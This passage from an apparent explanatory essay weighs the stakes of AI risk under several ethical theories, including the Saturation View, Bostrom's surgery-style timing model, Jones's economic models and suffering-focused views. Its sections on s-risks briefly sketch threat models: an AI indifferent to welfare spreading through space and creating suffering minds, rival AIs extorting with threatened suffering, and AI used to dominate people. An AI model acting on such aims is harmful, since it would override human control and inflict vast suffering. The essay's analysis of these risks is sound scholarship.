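If a future contains only one kind of experience, its value never reaches 6, so a future of identical blissful minds falls well short of the best one no matter how many minds it contains. The shortfall is much larger in the full theory, because the map is vastly larger and each experience affects only a tiny part of it.

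Copies still add value on this view. In a later reply to critics, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says two identical blissful lives are much better than one. He expects diminishing returns to matter only when the number of copies is enormous. Suppose it takes 10³⁶ copies to reach half the ceiling. Ninety billion copies of a good digital mind would then count almost exactly as they do on the total view. But 10⁴⁵ copies, enough to fill the Milky Way, would bring their part of the map to within a billionth of its ceiling. Expanding to 10⁵⁴ copies across all reachable galaxies could add at most that last billionth, while on the total view it would make the future a billion times better.

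Less is at stake in survival on this view, but a lot can still depend on how people use the future. MacAskill notes that even a joyful and varied future might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if all its lives were modelled on human ones. He adds that if people each chose the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, so a varied future could require coordination.

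On the average view, a large background population can make our survival matter far more than benefits to the living. On the Saturation View, by contrast, a background population makes our future less valuable if its members have already had huge numbers of experiences similar to ours, and makes no difference if their experiences were unlike ours.

The ceiling also limits fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs a large and certain one. If failure is worth nothing and a guaranteed outcome is worth 1% of the ceiling, a gamble needs more than a 1% chance of success to beat the guaranteed outcome. This protection is weaker when the guaranteed outcome is worth a smaller fraction of the ceiling. If a future confined to Earth were worth one part in 10²⁰ of the ceiling, a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of a nearly perfect future would still be about 100 times better in expectation.

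The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if it also assumes that barely good experiences can cover just a small part of the map. A reader commenting on *The Saturation View* objects that there may be so many distinct experiences that 10²⁰ barely good lives, all different, would be better than ten million excellent ones. Forethought offers some independent reasons for the assumption, for instance that a flash of creative insight cannot be barely good. It also argues that the assumption gives acceptable results, but this will not persuade anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion acceptable.

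### Very bad worlds and other objections

MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the most serious problem for his view. If suffering also has diminishing returns, then once a world contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering makes that world almost no worse. It could then be better to add a trillion more tormented copies of a mind along with one new, barely pleasant experience than to add nothing. This is very hard to accept, since each copy would suffer as much as the first.

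If suffering instead adds up without limit while happiness has a ceiling, the worst futures can be far worse than the best ones are good. Fanaticism also returns, because a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh an otherwise certain utopia. Forethought points out that any theory with a limit on badness faces a problem like the first one if it also requires maximising expected value. Setting the limit extremely high would avoid the problem in situations like today's, but would not remove it. A commenter on *The Saturation View* worries that the view already makes factory farming seem less bad. That would be true only if diminishing returns set in at billions of similar animals, but MacAskill has vastly larger numbers in mind.

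The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for welfare. He adds that people accept some less-than-perfect moments for a richer life, and that impartial ethics should treat choices across lives the same way. But a person who gives up a perfect moment gets a richer life in return, while someone who gets a worse life for the sake of variety elsewhere does not.

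*The Reified Referent* develops Thornley's point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one has a massage instead and enjoys it just as much. The second world is better on the Saturation View, though neither person would notice the difference. The essay concedes that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either, but argues that a sum at least counts only what people feel. This argument is a good reason to doubt that variety has value in itself, but it applies equally to the average view, on which a new life can make things worse by lowering an average that nobody feels.

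A reader of Forethought's summary gives a more extreme example. If enough people have already lived blissful lives and nobody has ever eaten anything like an M&M, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving vast numbers of people more bliss. The view does imply this, though only in a world so full of bliss that more of it adds almost nothing. Another reader asks why value should have a ceiling when it could grow without limit but ever more slowly, as a logarithm does. Copies would still have diminishing returns, but a large enough population could then justify almost any gamble.

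A reader of MacAskill's reply argues that in an infinite and varied universe, every kind of experience has already occurred infinitely often, so nothing we do could add value. Forethought suggests measuring value with numbers that allow infinitely small differences, so that an extra good life would still add some value. We could then rank our options, but the stakes of transformative AI would be infinitely small compared with the value of the universe.

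Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* accepts that variety matters but rejects the idea of a map. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so no theorist can work out the best future in advance. This is a strong reason to keep many ways of life open while people are still learning, even if variety has no value in itself. The argument leaves open whether a civilisation that had finished learning would lose anything by filling the galaxies with copies of one excellent life.

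## What is at stake for people who already exist?

On person-affecting views, the 10¹⁴ or more people who might live after us give us no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody is made worse off by never existing. People alive now still have a lot at stake, because AI could end their lives early or make them many times longer.

### Who counts

Presentism, which counts only present and past people, and necessitarianism, which counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, nearly agree about how bad extinction would be. The loss is 50 billion units if ten billion people die halfway through their lives, but zero if everyone becomes infertile and lives out a happy life.

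Asymmetric views count bad lives against an outcome but don't count good lives in its favour. If we add up the bad lives, humanity's survival can look like a disaster on these views. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will follow us and one in a thousand of them will have a life worth −5 units. Those lives subtract 500 billion units, ten times what people alive today would lose by dying halfway through their lives. Some philosophers avoid this result by treating the asymmetry as a claim about duty, on which we must not create bad lives and are free to choose whether to create good ones.

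None of these views gives us a reason to create happy digital minds, though all of them count such minds once they exist. On an asymmetric view, creating digital minds can make things worse. If 5% of 90 billion digital minds had lives at −5, they would subtract 22.5 billion units, and good lives among the other 95% would not offset that loss. The loss is larger than the 20 billion units that ten billion humans gain when their welfare rises from 10 to 12.

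### When a choice affects who exists

Suppose a company can build one of two digital minds, one with welfare 1 and the other with welfare 100. If it builds either, it surely ought to build the second. But building the first does not harm that mind, which would otherwise never exist, and not building the second harms nobody. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also arises for human generations, because any large change in how people live alters who has children with whom and when, and therefore who is born.

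On narrow person-affecting views, the company may build either mind. On wide views, it may build neither, but if it builds one, it must build the better-off one. If designers choose between 90 billion minds at welfare 4 and 90 billion different minds at 40, nothing is at stake on a narrow view, but 3.24 trillion units are at stake on a wide view, 162 times the humans' gain. Someone with a wide view can therefore think that the quality of the long-term future matters enormously, even if it does not matter whether there is one.

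Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that both the narrow and wide versions fail. Narrow views permit creating either a being at welfare 1 or a different being at welfare 100. Thornley adds a third option, creating both beings at welfare 10. Creating only the being at 1 now looks wrong, because creating both would be better for that being and would also give the other a good life. Creating both looks wrong too, because a single being at 100 seems better than two at 10. But if only creating the being at 100 is permissible, then adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create only the being at 1, which was permissible before.

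Thornley objects to wide views with a case in which the two choices come decades apart. Wide views imply that someone who knowingly creates the being at 1 must later create the one at 100, though they would have been free to create neither. Thornley thinks the earlier choice should not matter. Earlier choices often create obligations, as promises do, but here the person owes the second life to nobody. The argument reveals a drawback of these views, though a growing number of philosophers accept the narrow verdict in the original problem.

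### Bostrom's surgery argument

In 2003, Bostrom argued that the total view favours safety over speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what follows if only people alive today count. He leaves out digital minds and other possibilities that most people would find strange. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

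His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

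(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

The general condition includes quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

In the formula, m₀ and m₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula uses the ratio of the two risks because life expectancy is 1 ÷ m when the annual risk m is constant. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and from 33% to 67% for a life expectancy of 60 years.

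These limits do not show that anyone should launch at such odds, because waiting for a safer launch might be better than either option.

### How long to wait

To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then removes 2 percentage points of risk. But on his assumptions, about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the loss is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is about eight months. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

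| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless unless the risk is extreme. Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The next table shows their cumulative effect, row by row, when the starting risk is 50%.

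| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of centuries far ahead but barely reduces the loss from dying soon. A better life after launch favours launching sooner, since delay postpones the improvement. On the last row's assumptions, with risk falling by 10% a year, the launch still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone when it happens.

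Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario they already have it, and risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the following year and more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully and letting safety tests guide the decision. He also warns that a pause could push development into secret military projects or become permanent, and he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

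### The old, the young and the worst off

A single average hides a conflict between age groups. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first version of the model, the best delay is then about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many cannot wait for a safer launch. This conclusion would change if about 70 years made a full life and further years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects that idea. He thinks extra years seem unappealing mainly because old people are often frail and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients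 aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Treating the old and the young alike also distorts the main results. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right life expectancy, but it overstates how many people would die early in the delay, since most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a 20% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. On his other assumptions, the right wait is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

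Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the finished system existed, the best pause at a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 with less discounting. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom admits such progress could change the timing considerably but never estimates how likely it is. This is a serious gap because the model's case for speed depends on how many people die in the meantime.

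### Certain deaths and shared risks

The limit of 97% depends only on how many people a launch kills in expectation. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Another commenter therefore imagines a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years, so this launch passes the same test as a 97% risk of killing everyone. Most people would find it monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the 97% risk of killing everyone, because it leaves survivors who can have descendants.

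Bostrom replies that the limit shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves some people far worse off than others. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they do not justify the shared risk. Launching is also optimal in the later models at risks that would look appalling if they were expressed as a certain death toll.

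All these models also treat failure as death. A third commenter points out that superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude, perhaps because its owners used it to dominate everyone else. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the limit would fall from 97% to just under 49%. This possibility matters fully even on presentism, because the victims would be people alive today.

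### What living people want

Many critics object that Bostrom counts years of life and their quality but leaves out most of what people want. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, says that the analysis excludes his concern for future generations. He also faults Bostrom for not discussing whether people would consent to the risk. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks it makes little difference overall, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want a faster launch to save their grandparents.

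That reply covers only relationships between people alive now. Many of them also want humanity to continue, and even a modest wish for this can change how long a delay they would favor. One commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

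It is unclear how many people would accept that bargain. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The commenter also argues that falling birth rates show that people care little about future generations. But people who have few children can still care whether others have them.

Bostrom answers that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and he leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. This is a reasonable way to study a theory, but it means we cannot infer from his results what living people would choose, since they may want things that his measure of welfare leaves out.

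### What economists have found

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs extinction risk against economic growth as well as longer life. He finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth is worth only a finite amount.

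In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. If γ is 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best not to run the AI for either value of γ.

In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest acceptable risk if growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, with and without a fall in the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

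| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes so much difference because its value isn't subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. On Jones's assumptions, the discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk. Bostrom's limits are higher mainly because he assumes lives become 35 times longer, while Jones assumes they double. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

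Jones's model is not strictly person-affecting, because it also counts people born later. Concern for these future people does not always favour caution, even though extinction would prevent them from existing. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth immediately, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If the death rate halves, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations live longer too and the population grows.

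Other economists have looked at the timing. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model, which, after a later correction to his code, showed that a pause is best on some assumptions. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Aschenbrenner and Trammell think faster growth may get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman, by contrast, find that it can be best to delay a technology whose harms are irreversible.

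Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In his baseline case, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. This assumes that the risk of extinction is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, and the best amount can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little.

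Spending can pass this test without being the best way to help living people. Based on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion dollars of AI safety spending might cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. That would save 100,000 of ten billion living people in expectation, at $10,000 each. This is cheap by the US standard, but the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 people.

### Large stakes and different policies

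If AI extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 1,400, each living person would gain 170 units of welfare at the earlier rate of 0.125 a year. For ten billion people, that is 1.7 trillion units, 85 times the gain from raising their welfare from 10 to 12. On the total view, this is less than a five-hundredth of the 10¹⁵ units in the future in the cautious case, but very few other decisions could do as much for people alive today.

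These views can support very different policies. On the total view, removing one percentage point of extinction risk could be worth millions of years of delay. If only living people's welfare counts, a delay of a few years can do more harm than good, although heavy spending on safety may still be worthwhile. Someone with a wide view has a further reason to be careful about which digital minds people create. Someone with an asymmetric view might oppose creating any digital minds if even a few would have terrible lives.

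## What if preventing suffering matters most?

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. They range from views that give happiness no value to views that only give suffering some extra weight. To compare them, suppose AI leads to the creation of 90 billion digital minds, 99% with lives at welfare 4 and 1% with lives at −40. The good lives add 356.4 billion units and the bad ones subtract 36 billion, so on the total view, this population has a value of 320.4 billion.

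### From strict to moderate views

Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering and aims to minimise it. On this view the digital minds are worth −36 billion or less, since the bad moments in good lives count too. The main argument for the view is that suffering is especially urgent. Someone in agony needs it to stop, while someone who is calm, or was never born, has no comparable need for more pleasure. But the view implies that we should painlessly end all sentient life if we can, which many philosophers treat as a decisive objection.

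Weighted views count happiness too, but multiply suffering by some factor. The digital minds then become a net loss at any factor above 9.9. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld argues that many people would refuse to make one person suffer to give another slightly more pleasure. Their refusal supports giving suffering some extra weight, although they may refuse partly because they think it is wrong to harm one person to benefit another. It also doesn't establish how large the factor should be.

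Lexical views give reducing any amount of suffering priority over creating any amount of happiness. Threshold views give this priority only to suffering that is severe enough. If a life at −40 is past the threshold, then on a threshold view creating the digital minds is wrong, however many good lives come with the bad ones. Other views hold that we have an especially strong duty to reduce suffering, which can coexist with other duties, such as the duty not to kill.

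### Can happiness outweigh torture?

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold view from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that however many good lives there are, enough of these barely bad lives would outweigh them.

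The first claim implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than a million barely bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million barely bad lives, which contradicts the claim. For any number of good lives, some number of barely bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

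Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. The proof assumes that we can rank any two populations, but even without that assumption, ten billion tortured lives would outweigh any number of good ones. Ten billion is only one in 100 trillion of the 10²⁴ lives that Greaves and MacAskill expect. People who accept the total view reject the first claim. Someone could instead reject the second and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. If trillions of wild animals today have barely bad lives, the second claim also makes it much easier for their suffering to outweigh everything good in human lives.

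Some people support threshold views with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the way the city uses the child. He doesn't have the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, even if helping her would destroy that happiness.

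Threshold views seem to favour extinction, because someone in the future will probably live a tortured life. Mogensen replies that the threshold could be so extreme that we cannot be confident anyone will cross it. This reply is weaker if AI makes it possible to design minds that suffer more than any human can. Mogensen also points out that we cannot decide what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on "The weight of suffering"* adds that other principles of value could count against extinction, and questions whether extinction would be bad if people chose to stop having children. According to Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen concluded in a December 2025 interview that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

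### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental risks, where suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal; agential risks, where someone causes it on purpose; and natural risks, where it happens without anyone's involvement. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that s-risks are about as severe and likely as extinction risks, and that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent them.

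Lukas Gloor has also written about how this could happen. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so even an AI indifferent to welfare would probably spread through space. It might then build sentient robots or software components that learn through something like pain, or simulate evolution for research, including all the animals that suffered in it. It would have no reason to accept even a slight loss of efficiency to spare them. People who neglect digital minds could do similar harm. *Digital Minds* quotes a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly swamp other suffering.

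Conflict could also cause suffering. If one powerful AI cares about people and a rival does not, the rival could threaten to create suffering unless the first gives up its resources. Such threats work only against an agent that cares about suffering, so making AI share human values could create this danger as well as reduce others.

An AI's values could also be close to ours but wrong in some important way. If it tried to make as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood happiness, it might create enormous numbers of minds, some of which suffered. Or its designers might give it a fixed definition of suffering that left out simple digital minds. Gloor thinks most such failures would cause no more suffering than an AI with unrelated goals, but that the worst could cause far more.

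### When survival stops being good

Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of −k. Extinction has a value of 0. If the probability of the bad future is p, the expected value of survival is (1 − p) − p × k, so survival is worth having only when

1 − p > p × k

The table shows how large k can be before survival stops being good.

| Probability of the bad future | Break-even value of k |
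|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

The value of k depends on how much suffering the bad future contains and how much weight we give that suffering. If the bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, k is 1 on the total view, and survival is good if p is below 50%. If we give suffering 100 times as much weight, k is 100, and survival is bad even if p is only 1%. On strict negative utilitarianism, even a perfect future is worth nothing, so survival is good only if the survivors would reduce suffering that would otherwise happen.

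About a fifth of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected digital minds' collective welfare to be negative. This is a poor guide to p, the chance of a terrible long-term future, because the forecast covers only a decade and includes slightly negative outcomes. If p were 20%, survival would be bad for any k above 4.

The same arithmetic applies within a single future. Suppose 99% of lives are good and 1% are as bad as the others are good. If suffering gets more than 99 times as much weight as happiness, that future is worse than extinction. A civilisation that most people would call a utopia could therefore count as a disaster on some suffering-focused views.

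Even when survival has no expected value, what happens afterwards can matter enormously. If p is 1% and k is 99, reducing the risk of extinction is worth nothing. But if we could reduce p to 0.9%, survival would be worth a tenth as much as the good future.

### Gloor's case for working on AI

Gloor calls a view "downside-focused" if following it in practice mainly means preventing bad outcomes. He tentatively includes views on which preventing extreme suffering is 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best kinds of happiness. These numbers are hard to interpret because there is no agreed unit for comparing suffering with happiness.

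He asks readers to imagine a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that settlers fill space with suffering. Suppose the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a billion. Ensuring that the first future would be a paradise instead would prevent 0.1 units of expected suffering. Making the second one percentage point less likely would prevent 10 million units. Someone with a downside-focused view should therefore work on avoiding the worst futures rather than creating the best ones.

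This gives such a person little reason to prevent extinction from war or disease, and perhaps some reason not to, since human survival makes space settlement more likely. Gloor thinks the effect is fairly small. He estimates that at least 80% of these catastrophes would only delay settlement, because the survivors would eventually rebuild. The rebuilt civilisation might also have worse values, which is a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

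AI is different because a system that killed everyone might go on to settle space on its own. In that case, human extinction would not prevent vast suffering, and might remove the people most likely to object to it. Gloor therefore expects work on AI safety to be good on downside-focused views, though he is less sure about work that makes near misses more likely. He favours AI systems that people can correct, and warns against trying to give early systems a complete set of human values. He also supports preventing arms races and studying how AI systems could bargain without making threats. People who accept the total view also have good reasons to support these measures.

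One could argue that it is safer to preserve humanity and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Gloor replies that if careful, compassionate people are in charge, most of the danger has already passed, because the worst futures are mostly those in which such people never get to decide. This reply is strong for people who think good control of the future is far from guaranteed, but weaker for those who expect people to keep control and reflect carefully.

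Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that human survival has benefits even on suffering-focused views, because our descendants might relieve suffering elsewhere and keep out settlers who would cause more of it. Gloor gives less weight to suffering we might fail to prevent elsewhere, since the observable universe appears empty. He also argues that people with downside-focused views should cooperate with others who want humanity to survive rather than try to increase the risk of extinction, especially since they might be wrong about ethics.

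### Extinction and aversion to risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without giving suffering any extra value. He assumes the total view but replaces expected value maximisation with a rule that allows risk aversion. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight this rule gives each future.

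| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The rule comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. A function R represents a person's attitude to risk, and the weight of an outcome is

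R(probability of an outcome at least this good) − R(probability of a better one)

If R leaves probabilities unchanged, this gives ordinary expected value. The table instead uses an R that raises each probability to the power of 1.5, which gives more weight to worse outcomes. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a trip that was equally likely to turn up 100 new species or none about as much as a trip with 35 guaranteed.

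The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk-averse rule gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and spreads that probability over the other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. The donation gains about a billion units in ordinary expected value but loses about 9 million under the risk-averse rule. Under the same rule, a donation that raised the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 would gain about 9 million.

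This result depends on the happy future being unlikely. If the happy future had a 50% chance and the miserable one a 0.5% chance, their weights would be about 35% and 0.75%, and survival would be very good even for someone this averse to risk. Pettigrew also finds that the ranking changes if art, science and other achievements multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5. He remains agnostic about what to conclude, and hopes his paper won't change where people donate.

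Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not risk-averse may have to choose this way. He imagines a climber roped to seven others, some of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury. He thinks she should turn back, and that we should likewise give extra weight to the more risk-averse attitudes of the people our choices affect. Since most people are risk-averse, this may favour extinction.

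Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a better explanation is that the climber should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. They add that we cannot simply adopt the attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a child now or wait. A child born now would face a gamble between a very good and a very bad life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. By the cautious child's attitude they should wait, and by the risk-loving child's they should not, so either choice is wrong by the standards of the child they have. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* reaches a related conclusion, that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both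 respects them and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

Even someone very averse to risk could try to make the miserable future less likely without ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this is better than hastening extinction if both reduce the probability of the miserable future by the same amount, because it makes good futures more likely instead of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction. Realistic methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could fail to kill everyone and leave a worse world. This is a convincing reason not to hasten extinction, but it doesn't show that a risk-averse person should work to prevent extinction.

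They also show that the rule has a strange implication about waiting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on both Earth and another planet become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they become utopias, worth 100 each. A risk-averse person who squares the probabilities would prefer extinction on both planets. Humanity could go extinct now, or wait for a 50% chance to end the other civilisation too. Waiting seems better by this person's own preferences, but under the rule it is worth −15.5, while immediate extinction is worth −2. This is because the chance of ending both civilisations reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

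### Is the future likely to be good?

One reason for optimism is that people live longer than they used to, fewer children die, and moral concern has spread to more groups. People also try to make their lives go well, and few want to create suffering for its own sake, so we might expect people to put more deliberate effort into bringing about the best futures than the worst. Gloor himself thinks the future is probably good in expectation if happiness counts about as much as suffering. But while human lives improved, farmed animals' lives got worse and the number of these animals grew greatly, and most future beings might be as powerless as they are.

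*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers what follows if we cannot tell whether the long-term future will be good or bad. It cites evidence that political and economic forecasts can be little better than chance within a decade, while the usual arguments for preventing extinction rely on people living good lives for millions of years or more. If we are completely ignorant, good and bad futures of equal size are equally likely, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction then matters only for people alive today. On most of the paper's estimates, the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Thorstad considered would then cost more per year of life saved than the best global health charities.

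But complete ignorance is a strong assumption. Although we cannot predict events in detail, people's efforts to avoid suffering may still make a difference. One of the paper's models assumes that preventing extinction would save 10¹⁶ years of life. In that model, the biological programme beats those charities on most estimates even if the future has only a 50.1% chance of being good.

That small margin is enough only if a bad future is about as bad as a good one is good. In the two-future model, the chance of a good future has to be greater than k ÷ (1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1, 80% when k is 4 and 99% when k is 99. Historical progress might justify 80% confidence that the future will be good, but 99% is much harder to justify this way because AI could create a world with few precedents.

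## What do duties, rights and the value of humanity add?

The theories discussed so far disagree about whose welfare counts and how to add it up, but they all judge AI by its effects on welfare. Many people also believe that we have duties to each other that a better outcome cannot override, or that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. On some of these views, we cannot state the stakes as a number, because the most important question is whether an act wrongs someone.

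### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

According to contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes two limits that Scanlon places on the reasons for rejecting a principle. Each reason must belong to an individual, so people cannot add their complaints together. It also cannot appeal to impersonal value, such as there being more happiness in the world.

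Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes her conclusion that extinction would not be wrong if it caused no involuntary harm to people alive now.

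On Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, the stakes include only what happens to living people, and the 10¹⁴ or more people who might follow them add nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek object that Finneron-Burns assumes, without good reason, that nonexistence cannot harm a merely possible person. But even if possible people have claims, contractualists cannot add those claims together.

### Small risks to very many people

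In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) grants that future people have ordinary claims to our help but argues that these claims are usually too weak to matter. She imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. In a country of 100 million people, the research would cut each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, saving 50 lives in expectation.

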